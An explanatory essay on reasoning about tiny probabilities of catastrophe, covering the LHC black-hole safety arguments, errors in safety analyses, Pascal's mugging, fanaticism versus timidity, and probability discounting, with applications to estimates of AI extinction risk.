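Physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, faced a harder question than Bethe had, because they were building a machine to explore physics that nobody understood. Their Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. Some people feared that a collision would create a tiny black hole, which might sink into the Earth and gradually swallow the planet.

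### Why physicists thought the collider was safe

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compare the energy of each proton collision to that of two colliding mosquitoes. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, this is far too little to make a black hole. A disaster therefore needed a chain of antecedents:

1. Space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances.
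2. Gravity becomes strong enough for the LHC to make black holes.
3. The black holes last instead of decaying at once.
4. Some of them move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.
5. They grow fast enough to destroy the Earth within the lifetime of the sun.

The whole chain can't be more probable than its least probable link, but physicists had already been too confident about the second link. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that in 1999, when a smaller collider on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), was about to start, the physicist Frank Wilczek said it was not credible that it would make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that physicists also gave an assurance that no collider would be able to make them for the foreseeable future. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make black holes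 if there were extra dimensions of the right kind.

CERN's next safety report, in 2003, relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that black holes evaporate. Pairs of particles appear at the edge of a black hole, and when one falls in, the other can escape as radiation. The black hole loses energy this way, and a tiny one would vanish almost instantly. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

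CERN then commissioned further work. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) give a more general reason to expect such black holes to decay quickly. In quantum mechanics, if particles can combine to make a black hole, the black hole can also break up into particles, and it should do so in roughly 10^-27 seconds. Giddings and Mangano then suppose that all the arguments for decay are wrong and ask what a lasting black hole would do.

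Part of the answer comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. A cosmic ray needs about 7,000 times the energy of an LHC collision to have the same effect, because its target is standing still and most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Even so, more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with enough energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in total in each of its two main detectors. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the sun about a billion.

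This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at nearly the speed of light, while some of the LHC's might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Most black holes made by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge, which would make them lose speed in matter and stop inside the Earth or the sun. The survival of both is therefore evidence that charged black holes are safe. But a neutral one would hit something only about once as it passed through the Earth and would fly out the other side, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence about neutral black holes.

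Giddings and Mangano filled this gap in the argument by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, dead stars dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance over which extra dimensions strengthen its gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth wouldn't grow significantly within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs known to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so they cover every case. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

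### Inside and outside the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a different kind of doubt. They pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that even careful experts make mistakes without noticing. If X is the catastrophe and S is the claim that the safety argument contains no fatal error, the law of total probability gives:

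P(X) = P(S) × P(X given S) + P(not S) × P(X given not S)

A safety report gives P(X given S), the probability of X assuming the argument is sound. But anyone deciding whether to switch on a collider needs P(X), which also accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong.

Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The first term is 0.999 × 10^-9, and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The table keeps both one in 1,000 chances and varies the calculated probability.

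| Probability calculated in the report | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 50 million | 1.02 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
| 10^-40 | 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

Practical Ethics' *These are not the probabilities you are looking for* cites the figure of one in 50 million for another feared disaster, in which the LHC makes a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of the same. Replacing a calculated probability of one in a billion with one of 10^-40 lowers the overall probability by only about 0.1%. If the catastrophe happened after such a calculation, almost everyone would conclude that somebody had made a mistake, rather than that an event with a probability of 10^-40 had occurred.

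About 6.5 billion people were alive in 2008, so a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth meant an expected loss of 6.5 lives, and a one-in-a-million chance meant 6,500.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts. The underlying theory must be adequate (T), the model must apply it adequately to the case (M), and the calculations must be correct (C):

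P(S) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody knew yet that radioactivity was producing more heat. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but the explosion released 15. More than half the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would contribute almost nothing. The usual explanation is that fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which gave the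 bomb extra fuel. Simulations at Los Alamos in 2024 suggested that lithium-7 had added little to the explosion, so this explanation may be wrong. Radioactive powder from the test fell on inhabited islands, and on Rongelap people took it for snow and played in it. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew.

Castle Bravo's designers were experts in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high, so it is good evidence that careless people aren't the only ones who make such errors. It doesn't show how common these errors are, because Ord and colleagues chose it as an example of failure. The explosion was about three times as large as predicted. An error of that size would not have changed Bethe's conclusion that a nuclear bomb wouldn't ignite the air, because his calculation had a margin of many powers of ten.

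Ord and colleagues looked at retractions to estimate how common errors are. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know that lives are at stake. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal were wrong.

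None of these rates is quite what the formula needs. The errors in the two journals were mostly in rounding and copying, which may not affect a paper's conclusion, and physicists assessing a possible global catastrophe probably check their work more carefully than most. But many flawed papers are never retracted, and a long argument has many places where an error can occur. One analysis put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

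Collider safety arguments have also failed more often than one time in 1,000. The 1999 assurance lasted two years. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that colliders must be safe because cosmic rays haven't destroyed the Earth. Even if cosmic rays destroyed most planets, anyone asking the question would live on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

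### How dangerous a mistake would be

In both cases physicists found a serious flaw, repaired the argument and again concluded that colliders were safe. This suggests that P(not S) can be fairly high while P(X given not S) is very low. Similarly, 7 is still prime even if a pupil's proof of it contains a mistake. Even if Hawking was wrong about evaporation, the LHC could destroy the Earth only if extra dimensions existed and the other steps in the chain were also true.

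Suppose P(X given not S) is one in a billion instead of one in 1,000. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the second term falls to one in a trillion, and the expected loss falls from 6,500 lives to less than a hundredth of a life.

Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, P(X given not S) would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, but the chain of antecedents is such an argument. A figure of 0.15% would mean that out of every 10,000 ways the physicists might have slipped up, about 15 end with the destruction of the Earth. That seems far too many when most slips, such as a wrong number in the white-dwarf calculation, have no bearing on whether the LHC can make black holes.

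They admit that nobody has much idea what P(X given not S) is. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes put both P(not S) and P(X given not S) at one in 1,000 or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about superintelligent AI, objected to putting any number on P(X given not S). In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he complained that such invented figures give "very shaky reasoning an undue air of authority".

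P(not S) could reasonably be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and P(X given not S) anywhere from one in a billion to one in 100. The low figures give an expected loss of 0.00065 lives, and the high ones give 650,000. These inputs are too vague for the formula to settle whether to run the LHC. But it does show that the dispute is mostly about P(X given not S), and that physicists gain almost nothing by refining a calculated risk from 10^-20 to 10^-40.

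Yudkowsky would rather have debated the general rule of banning physics experiments unless people are absolutely certain they are safe. He conceded that avoiding numbers made him inconsistent. A lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the LHC, yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

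### Does every absurd fear get a floor?

If any argument may be wrong, it seems that every fear, however silly, must have at least some minimum probability. For example, nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, says that people who use such doubts as a reason to close colliders do a disservice to science.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has described how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. The LHC is different because somebody has described a mechanism, however improbable, by which running it would be worse than leaving it off.

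Probability theory also limits how many fears can have a high minimum probability. Suppose somebody invents ten million stories about how the world will end tomorrow, no two of which can both be true. They can't each have a one in a million chance, because the total would be 1,000%. Most of them must be much less likely than that, even if nobody has written a good argument against any of them. Whether people should round such tiny probabilities down to zero is a separate question.

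Ord and colleagues also considered the chance that their own argument was wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million. The average is then about one in 10 million. Even serious doubt about their method therefore reduces the correction only tenfold, from a factor of 1,000 to about 100.

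### Adding independent arguments

A physics paper with a new argument can greatly reduce the worry that the safety analysis is wrong, though Yudkowsky was right that no paper can remove it completely. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, both fail only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is one in 1,000, the lowest risk we can claim falls from one in a million to one in a billion. A third such argument would lower it to one in a trillion. Redoing the first argument with more precise figures helps much less, because any wrong assumption would remain.

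Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way. The first argument is that black holes evaporate, and the second is that charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped in the Earth or the sun. The second works only if the black holes keep their charge. They would lose it through a process that relies on much the same physics as evaporation, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, black holes probably stay charged. The second argument is therefore most reliable when the first fails.

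The third argument, about dense stars, uses well-tested physics and astronomical observations. It also avoids the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found, because people on Earth would survive the destruction of distant white dwarfs and could see that they were missing.

Two arguments are rarely as independent as they look, though. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the second has a one in 10 chance of failing when the first does, both will fail one time in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Johnson recounts, for example, that one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test in 2007 because the engineers and four engineering reviews had all overlooked a simple balance of forces. If each review had independently had a 90% chance of catching the mistake, all four would have missed it only one time in 10,000, so the reviewers more likely shared an assumption.

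Johnson thinks something similar could happen with safety reviews, because almost every expert on a new collider has some connection with it. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked there, including Mangano, whose paper the review relied on. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that nobody could yet rule out a disaster, and Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points before the LHC started. Ellis later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", since the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. He may well have been right, but reviewers who are already sure of the answer are less likely to notice a mistake. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk objectively and another argue that the danger is real.

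The LHC came close to its full energy in 2015 without destroying the Earth. This does little to settle the dispute about probabilities, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the chance of disaster had been one in a million.

### Confidence about an intelligence explosion

Ord and colleagues note that allowing for mistakes lowers extremely high probabilities just as it raises extremely low ones. It should therefore make people less certain, whether they are sure that an intelligence explosion is impossible or sure that one is coming. To apply the formula, each person needs a fallback probability, the one they would give if they learned that their argument was worthless.

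Suppose a sceptic has an argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and an enthusiast has an argument that it is 99% likely. Suppose each argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, and that both people have a fallback of 10%. These numbers are invented. The overall probabilities are:

- sceptic: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%
- enthusiast: 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1 = about 81%

The sceptic, who thought an intelligence explosion impossible, now has to give it a one in 50 chance. The enthusiast still thinks it likely, but the chance that it won't happen has risen from 1% to 19%.

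The fallback, meaning the probability that remains if the argument is wrong, is much higher for an intelligence explosion than it was for a dangerous black hole at the LHC. A mistake in the white-dwarf calculation would still leave no particular reason to expect such a black hole, whereas AI companies are trying to automate their own research even if an argument against an explosion fails. A single argument can therefore justify a far lower probability for the black hole than for the explosion. A 20% chance of error may also be too low for arguments on either side of the AI question, because nobody has laws of AI progress comparable to the well-tested laws that physicists relied on.

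A sceptic could lower the floor by adding arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did, but the new arguments would need to be fairly independent of the old ones and of each other. If a sceptic already argues that computers can't understand anything, arguing that they can't be creative adds little, because a machine that disproved one claim would probably disprove the other. An argument that chip factories take years to build would add more, since it could be right even if machines turned out to be brilliant researchers. Enthusiasts have the same problem if they cite five forecasts that all extend the same trend, because all five will be wrong if the trend ends.

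## The devil's deals: when is a probability too small to count?

People who allow for mistakes in a safety argument usually end up with a small probability of disaster that they can't eliminate. If the disaster is big enough, even a minute probability gives an alarming expected loss. Some critics of warnings about AI regard this reasoning as a trick. One of them, Oren Etzioni, who proposed the canaries, likened it to Pascal's wager. In the article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints, he called it a silly argument that "can be used to justify just about anything".

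### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, a 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should bet on the existence of God. A believer gains an eternity in heaven if God exists, and loses only a few worldly pleasures if he doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the bet looks worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists.

According to The New Republic, Denis Diderot answered that an imam could say the same. Etzioni imagines a God who sends people to hell for every Christian act. If each of these Gods has some chance of existing, every choice has both an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, so we can't use the calculation to choose.

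The philosopher Don Howard made a similar charge against Elon Musk, who had warned in 2017 that AI could destroy humanity. Howard argued that if extinction is infinitely bad, the slightest chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. Nobody could then build anything new, because every innovation carries some tiny risk of an unimagined cataclysm. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* repeated the complaint in September 2026, arguing that almost any cost looks tolerable when weighed against extinction.

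Howard's objection works against arguments that rely on infinite losses. But if people instead count extinction as a very large finite loss, the size of the probability matters again.

Finite payoffs can still cause trouble, as Nick Bostrom showed in 2009 with a case called Pascal's mugging. Kosonen (2022) retells it in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. Suppose the money would otherwise buy you one happy day. If you maximise expected value, you should pay unless the chance that he is telling the truth is below 10^-18. If you are confident enough to refuse, he can promise more days.

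The devil gains nothing by promising more if every tenfold increase in the promise makes him at least ten times less likely to keep it. But you would need a reason to think your confidence should always fall that fast.

Some arguments about existential risk do use numbers like the mugger's. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10^52 digital lives. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, but lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still save 10^30 lives in expectation. (Bostrom puts the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is less than his own figures imply.) Etzioni's charge is fair against someone who relies on this calculation alone.

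Most prominent warnings about AI don't rely on a tiny probability of an astronomical payoff. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone will die because of AI at about 50%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discusses an Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10% by 2030. These estimates may be far too high, but someone who believes them doesn't need an astronomical payoff to justify worrying. *Response to Oren Etzioni* points out that people wear seatbelts and insure their houses against much less likely harms.

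The writer Cory Doctorow revived the charge in April 2026, after a debate with Yoshua Bengio. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" Companies have spent $1.4 trillion without producing the superhuman machine that Bengio expects, and believers can always say that the next trillion will produce it. This is a real problem if the stake is infinite, because any remaining probability is enough to justify continuing the wager. A person with a finite stake can lose, because repeated failures should lower the probability until the expected loss no longer justifies continuing.

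### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem extends beyond muggers and Gods. In their story, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour, you have made 50,000 trades.

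| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 2,301 | 10^2,301 | 10% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 23,014 | 10^23,014 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so each looks worth taking. But after the last one you will almost certainly die that night, although you could have had a year for certain.

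Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure gain, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better. Other philosophers call this fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** there are cases in which no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a very slight fall in the probability of getting it.
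- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If timidity is false, some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability. Starting from a sure gain, you can therefore trade for a better gamble, then trade that gamble for a better one still. A finite number of these trades can bring the probability as close to zero as you like. If betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure gain, so recklessness follows. The proof doesn't depend on the numbers in the story or on the rule of maximising expected value.

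The same argument works for harms. Suppose a man faces one day of pain for certain, and the devil offers him a 99.9% chance of ten days instead. That seems worse, and so does each further offer of ten times as much pain with a slightly lower probability. By transitivity, a one in 5 × 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 days of pain is worse than one day for certain. Yet most people would surely take the tiny chance.

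Warnings about catastrophes resemble this version, because heeding them means accepting a definite loss to avoid an uncertain harm. That is unremarkable at ordinary probabilities. Jeffrey Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) describes a woman with a cough who misses her mother's birthday party in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. She probably has an allergy, so her sacrifice will probably achieve nothing, but it may still be the right choice. It is harder to say how far this reasoning should extend to smaller probabilities.

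Giving up transitivity is an unattractive solution. If you prefer each of the devil's deals to the one before but prefer the first to the last, you will pay him a small fee to return to the first, and he can then offer you the same series again.

### A ceiling on value

You could refuse the devil if each extra year of life were worth less than the one before, and the total value of a life had a limit. Suppose that n years are worth n/(n + 100), so that no life is worth more than 1. The expected value of your ticket rises to 0.9940 after five trades and falls to 0.9939 after six. You would stop with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and turn down a 99.4% chance of a million.

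That may be reasonable for one person's life, since it isn't obvious that a million years would be much better than 100,000. It is harder to accept for saving other people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Suppose somebody changes the raffle so that a win saves 10,000 people, except in one winning case in a hundred, when it saves 999. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the exceptional case to 998. After 1,000 such changes, each surely an improvement, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody, which is the kind of exchange the timid person refused.

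A ceiling on value also makes the worth of an act depend, strangely, on distant events. If the universe already contained enough happy lives to be close to the limit, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have hardly any value. A person deciding whether to help them would have to know what had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

If there is a ceiling on harm, then enough suffering makes further suffering almost irrelevant. If a disaster that killed ten billion people were already close to the limit, a disaster that killed a trillion could be preferable if it were very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on harm especially hard to believe, because further years of misery seem just as bad as earlier ones.

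### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, an idea philosophers call Nicolausian discounting. Its supporters have to choose a threshold, and in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* Kosonen lists some very different choices. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, prefers one in two quadrillion but lets people set their own threshold within reason.

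Monton gets his figure from the St Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first outcome adds ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected prize, the second adds ¼ × $4 = $1, and each later one adds another dollar, so the expected prize is infinite. Monton would pay only $50 to play. That price makes sense if he ignores any outcome that takes more than 50 tosses, which puts his threshold between 1/2^50 and 1/2^51.

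He ignores such chances because people live only once. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates this by comparing a certain gain of 990 with a gamble that has a 0.1% chance of winning a million and a 99.9% chance of losing 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01, and would be the better choice for someone who could take it millions of times, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10.

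A threshold stops the devil's trades only once the chance of living past tonight is already tiny. Someone with Buffon's threshold can still make 9,205 trades, which reduce that chance to about one in 10,000. Someone with Monton's can make about 35,200. Close to any threshold, a tiny change in probability also matters more than any prize. Monton would ignore a chance of saving everyone if it fell just below his threshold, but take seriously a chance of saving one person if it fell just above.

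Kosonen raises the further problem that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely people describe it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next 25 years, spread evenly over that time. The table shows the chance that it begins within a particular period, and who would ignore that chance.

| When the explosion begins | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
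|---|---|---|---|---|
| At some time in the 25 years | 1 in 10 | counts | counts | counts |
| On one particular day | 1 in 91,000 | ignored | counts | counts |
| In one particular hour | 1 in 2.2 million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| In one particular microsecond | 1 in 7.9 quadrillion | ignored | ignored | ignored |

Dividing a danger into microseconds makes the probability in each one tiny but doesn't reduce the total danger. A rule for ignoring every outcome below a threshold must therefore specify which description of the outcomes to use. With the one in 10,000 daily chance of death in Buffon's example, a man who ignored the risk every morning would have a 31% chance of dying within ten years.

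One remedy is to treat outcomes as the same if they are equally good. This doesn't help much if each extra second before a catastrophe adds a little value, since a catastrophe at each moment then counts as a different outcome.

Tarsney mentions a related argument by another philosopher, Cibinel. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, as in a raffle with a million tickets and a different prize for each. Ignoring them all would be absurd, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a way to decide which outcomes to count. Cibinel argues that any such method either brings back recklessness or makes people's preferences circular.

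### Trimming the extremes

A more careful version, tail discounting, avoids the problem of description. You list the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into a thousand versions doesn't matter, because the versions stay next to one another in the list.

Kosonen thinks that someone who does this would still count extinction, even if it were very unlikely. Suppose you ignore the worst one in 10,000 outcomes and the best one in 10,000, and think extinction has a one in a million chance. If you also think there is a 1% chance of a future with enough suffering to be worse than extinction, then extinction is not among the worst one in 10,000, so you would count it at its full probability. If you thought nothing could be worse than extinction, you would ignore it at one in a million, but not at 1%.

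Tail discounting has another weakness, which Kosonen calls a big problem. A person who follows it may end up paying for something he could have kept for free, a trap economists call a money pump. Suppose a man ignores the best and worst 1% of outcomes. He holds a ticket that pays a million dollars if a ten-sided die and then a twenty-sided die both show a one. The chance is one in 200, so he gives the ticket no value. He pays ten cents to swap it for another ticket, which pays $10 if the ten-sided die shows a one.

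The first die shows a one. His old ticket would now have a 5% chance of winning a million dollars, which is above his threshold, so he pays another ten cents to get it back. He now has the ticket he started with and is 20 cents poorer. If the first die had shown anything else, both tickets would have been worthless and he would have lost ten cents. Either way, he would have been better off keeping the first ticket.

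He could avoid the trap by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. But then he would have to choose $10 over a 5% chance of a million dollars, although by his own rule he should take the gamble.

### Accepting recklessness

Hayden Wilkinson (2022) defends the remaining option. He starts from a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs, on which some large enough increase in the prize always makes up for some small fall in its probability. For example, saving ten billion people with probability 0.999999 seems far better than saving one person for certain. Together with transitivity, the principle leads to recklessness in the same way as the devil's deals.

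Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects recklessness may have to make a choice that she knows she would reject if she learned more. Suppose she doesn't know how happy people were in the ancient Indus Valley. She may prefer a safe option today while knowing that she would prefer the risky one whatever historians discovered. It seems irrational to keep a preference that any possible discovery would reverse.

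Reckless people have the same problem, though. If a reckless person played a St Petersburg game that paid in happy lives instead of dollars, he would exchange whatever finite number he won for another turn, because the expected number of lives in a new game is infinite. Yet before the first game, he had no reason to think the second would be any better. Russell therefore finds that the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument is inconsistent with the recklessness it is meant to support. He shows that a restricted version of the principle can still support recklessness, but does not say which side is right.

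Kosonen's story "Pascal's Hell" shows how badly recklessness could turn out. Satan offers to toss a coin and create an enormous number of happy planets if it lands heads. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for 50 years, and then he will repeat the offer. The chance of getting even one head in 20 million offers is almost unimaginably small, but Pascal accepts because the number of planets is large enough to outweigh it. Humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years, and Pascal remains satisfied that he made the right choice.

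A reckless person must also accept the original wager. He prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite reward to any modest sure gain, so he must also prefer the same chance of an infinite reward. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a new way to compare infinite amounts, but warns that this may not solve the problem, because very large finite amounts raise a similar one.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests escaping the trilemma by giving up formal rules in such cases. People made sensible choices long before anyone invented decision theory, and a model that works for ordinary gambles may fail for enormous ones. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in a comment that this doesn't tell anyone what to do, and that any settled way of answering the devil, formal or not, must still be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replied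 that it is reasonable not to commit to an answer in advance. That may be enough for someone who never has to make such a choice, but it doesn't help a charity that has to decide how to spend its money this year.

Tarsney prefers a middle position, in which reason requires neither recklessness nor its opposite. A person could consider a sure gain and a tiny chance of something vastly better, and rank neither above the other. This avoids the worst consequences of both extremes, but again leaves some decisions open.

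### When the evidence gives out

Hayley Clatterbuck, who wrote the Rethink Priorities article, thinks the case for rounding down is strongest when nobody knows what the small probability is. The chance of 50 tails in a row from a fair coin is tiny but known exactly, whereas nobody can work out whether the mugger's chance of having magical powers is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

She compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. If the evidence can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, people may sometimes treat it as zero. The threshold then depends on how good the evidence is, so it is less arbitrary than Buffon's. Monton similarly argues that if you hand the mugger your wallet, you may miss a second mugger who would have offered twice as much, and nobody can compare the two chances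 reliably.

Clatterbuck doesn't recommend rounding down every vague probability. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and the probability that a missile would stop it is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. Wasting a missile would be much less serious than missing a chance to save everyone, so she thinks people should lean towards the higher figure. Rounding down makes more sense when there are many remote possibilities on both sides. For example, a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards the Earth. Work on AI safety might likewise backfire, so counting only the remote chance that it helps would be misleading.

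In an Irish Times article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless". She mentions a group of forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, and a study that put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. She thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

These forecasts cover different events and periods, but they suggest that nobody has a precise figure. This uncertainty doesn't justify rounding down to zero. If someone can't tell whether a risk is 0.4% or 30%, even her lowest figure is one in 250. To treat the risk as negligible, she would need evidence that it might be close to zero.

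### One in ten and one in ten billion

The chance that a disaster will happen is different from the chance that one person's effort will prevent it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But even if the risk of extinction is high, mathematicians may not be able to reduce it by that much. If they had only a one in a million chance of doing so, the expected gain would be about eight lives.

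A *Summary* of one of Kosonen's papers estimates that a $10,000 gift to AI safety work would lower the chance of extinction from AI this century by about one in 10 billion, and that the same gift to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about 2.5 lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the gift to AI safety would save 0.8 lives in expectation. It would do better than the malaria gift only if more than 25 billion lives were at stake, so the comparison depends on counting people who haven't been born yet.

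Kosonen thinks discounting gives the strongest argument against working on existential risk in this case. Whatever the donor does, a catastrophe may be bound to happen or bound not to. The remaining possibility, that her gift will determine whether it happens, is so unlikely that she might ignore it.

However, Kosonen and Chappell both give examples in which this reasoning would be disastrous. Suppose that a billion people could each fire a missile at an asteroid, and that each missile independently had a one in a billion chance of stopping it. If they all fired, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one missile would stop it. If everyone ignored chances below one in 100 million, nobody would fire. Paying the mugger is different because he either has magical powers or doesn't, so a billion people who paid him would have hardly any more chance of success than one person would.

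A commenter on the summary objects that a donor controls only her own gift, so she has no reason to care what a billion people could achieve together. This objection is serious for an individual, but less so for a government that can pay for the whole effort. The summary cautiously assumes that the risk from AI is only 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. That would lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 100,000, which Condorcet would count but Buffon wouldn't. If the risk were 10%, removing the same share would lower the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, which both would count.

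Tarsney adds that most practical decisions don't involve tiny probabilities of an outcome. A voter's favourite candidate usually has a middling chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. A donor may lower the chance of extinction from 10% to slightly less. Neither survival nor extinction is improbable, so a rule of ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't apply to the change. Tarsney shows that people who use tail discounting or put a ceiling on value can still give such small changes a great deal of weight.

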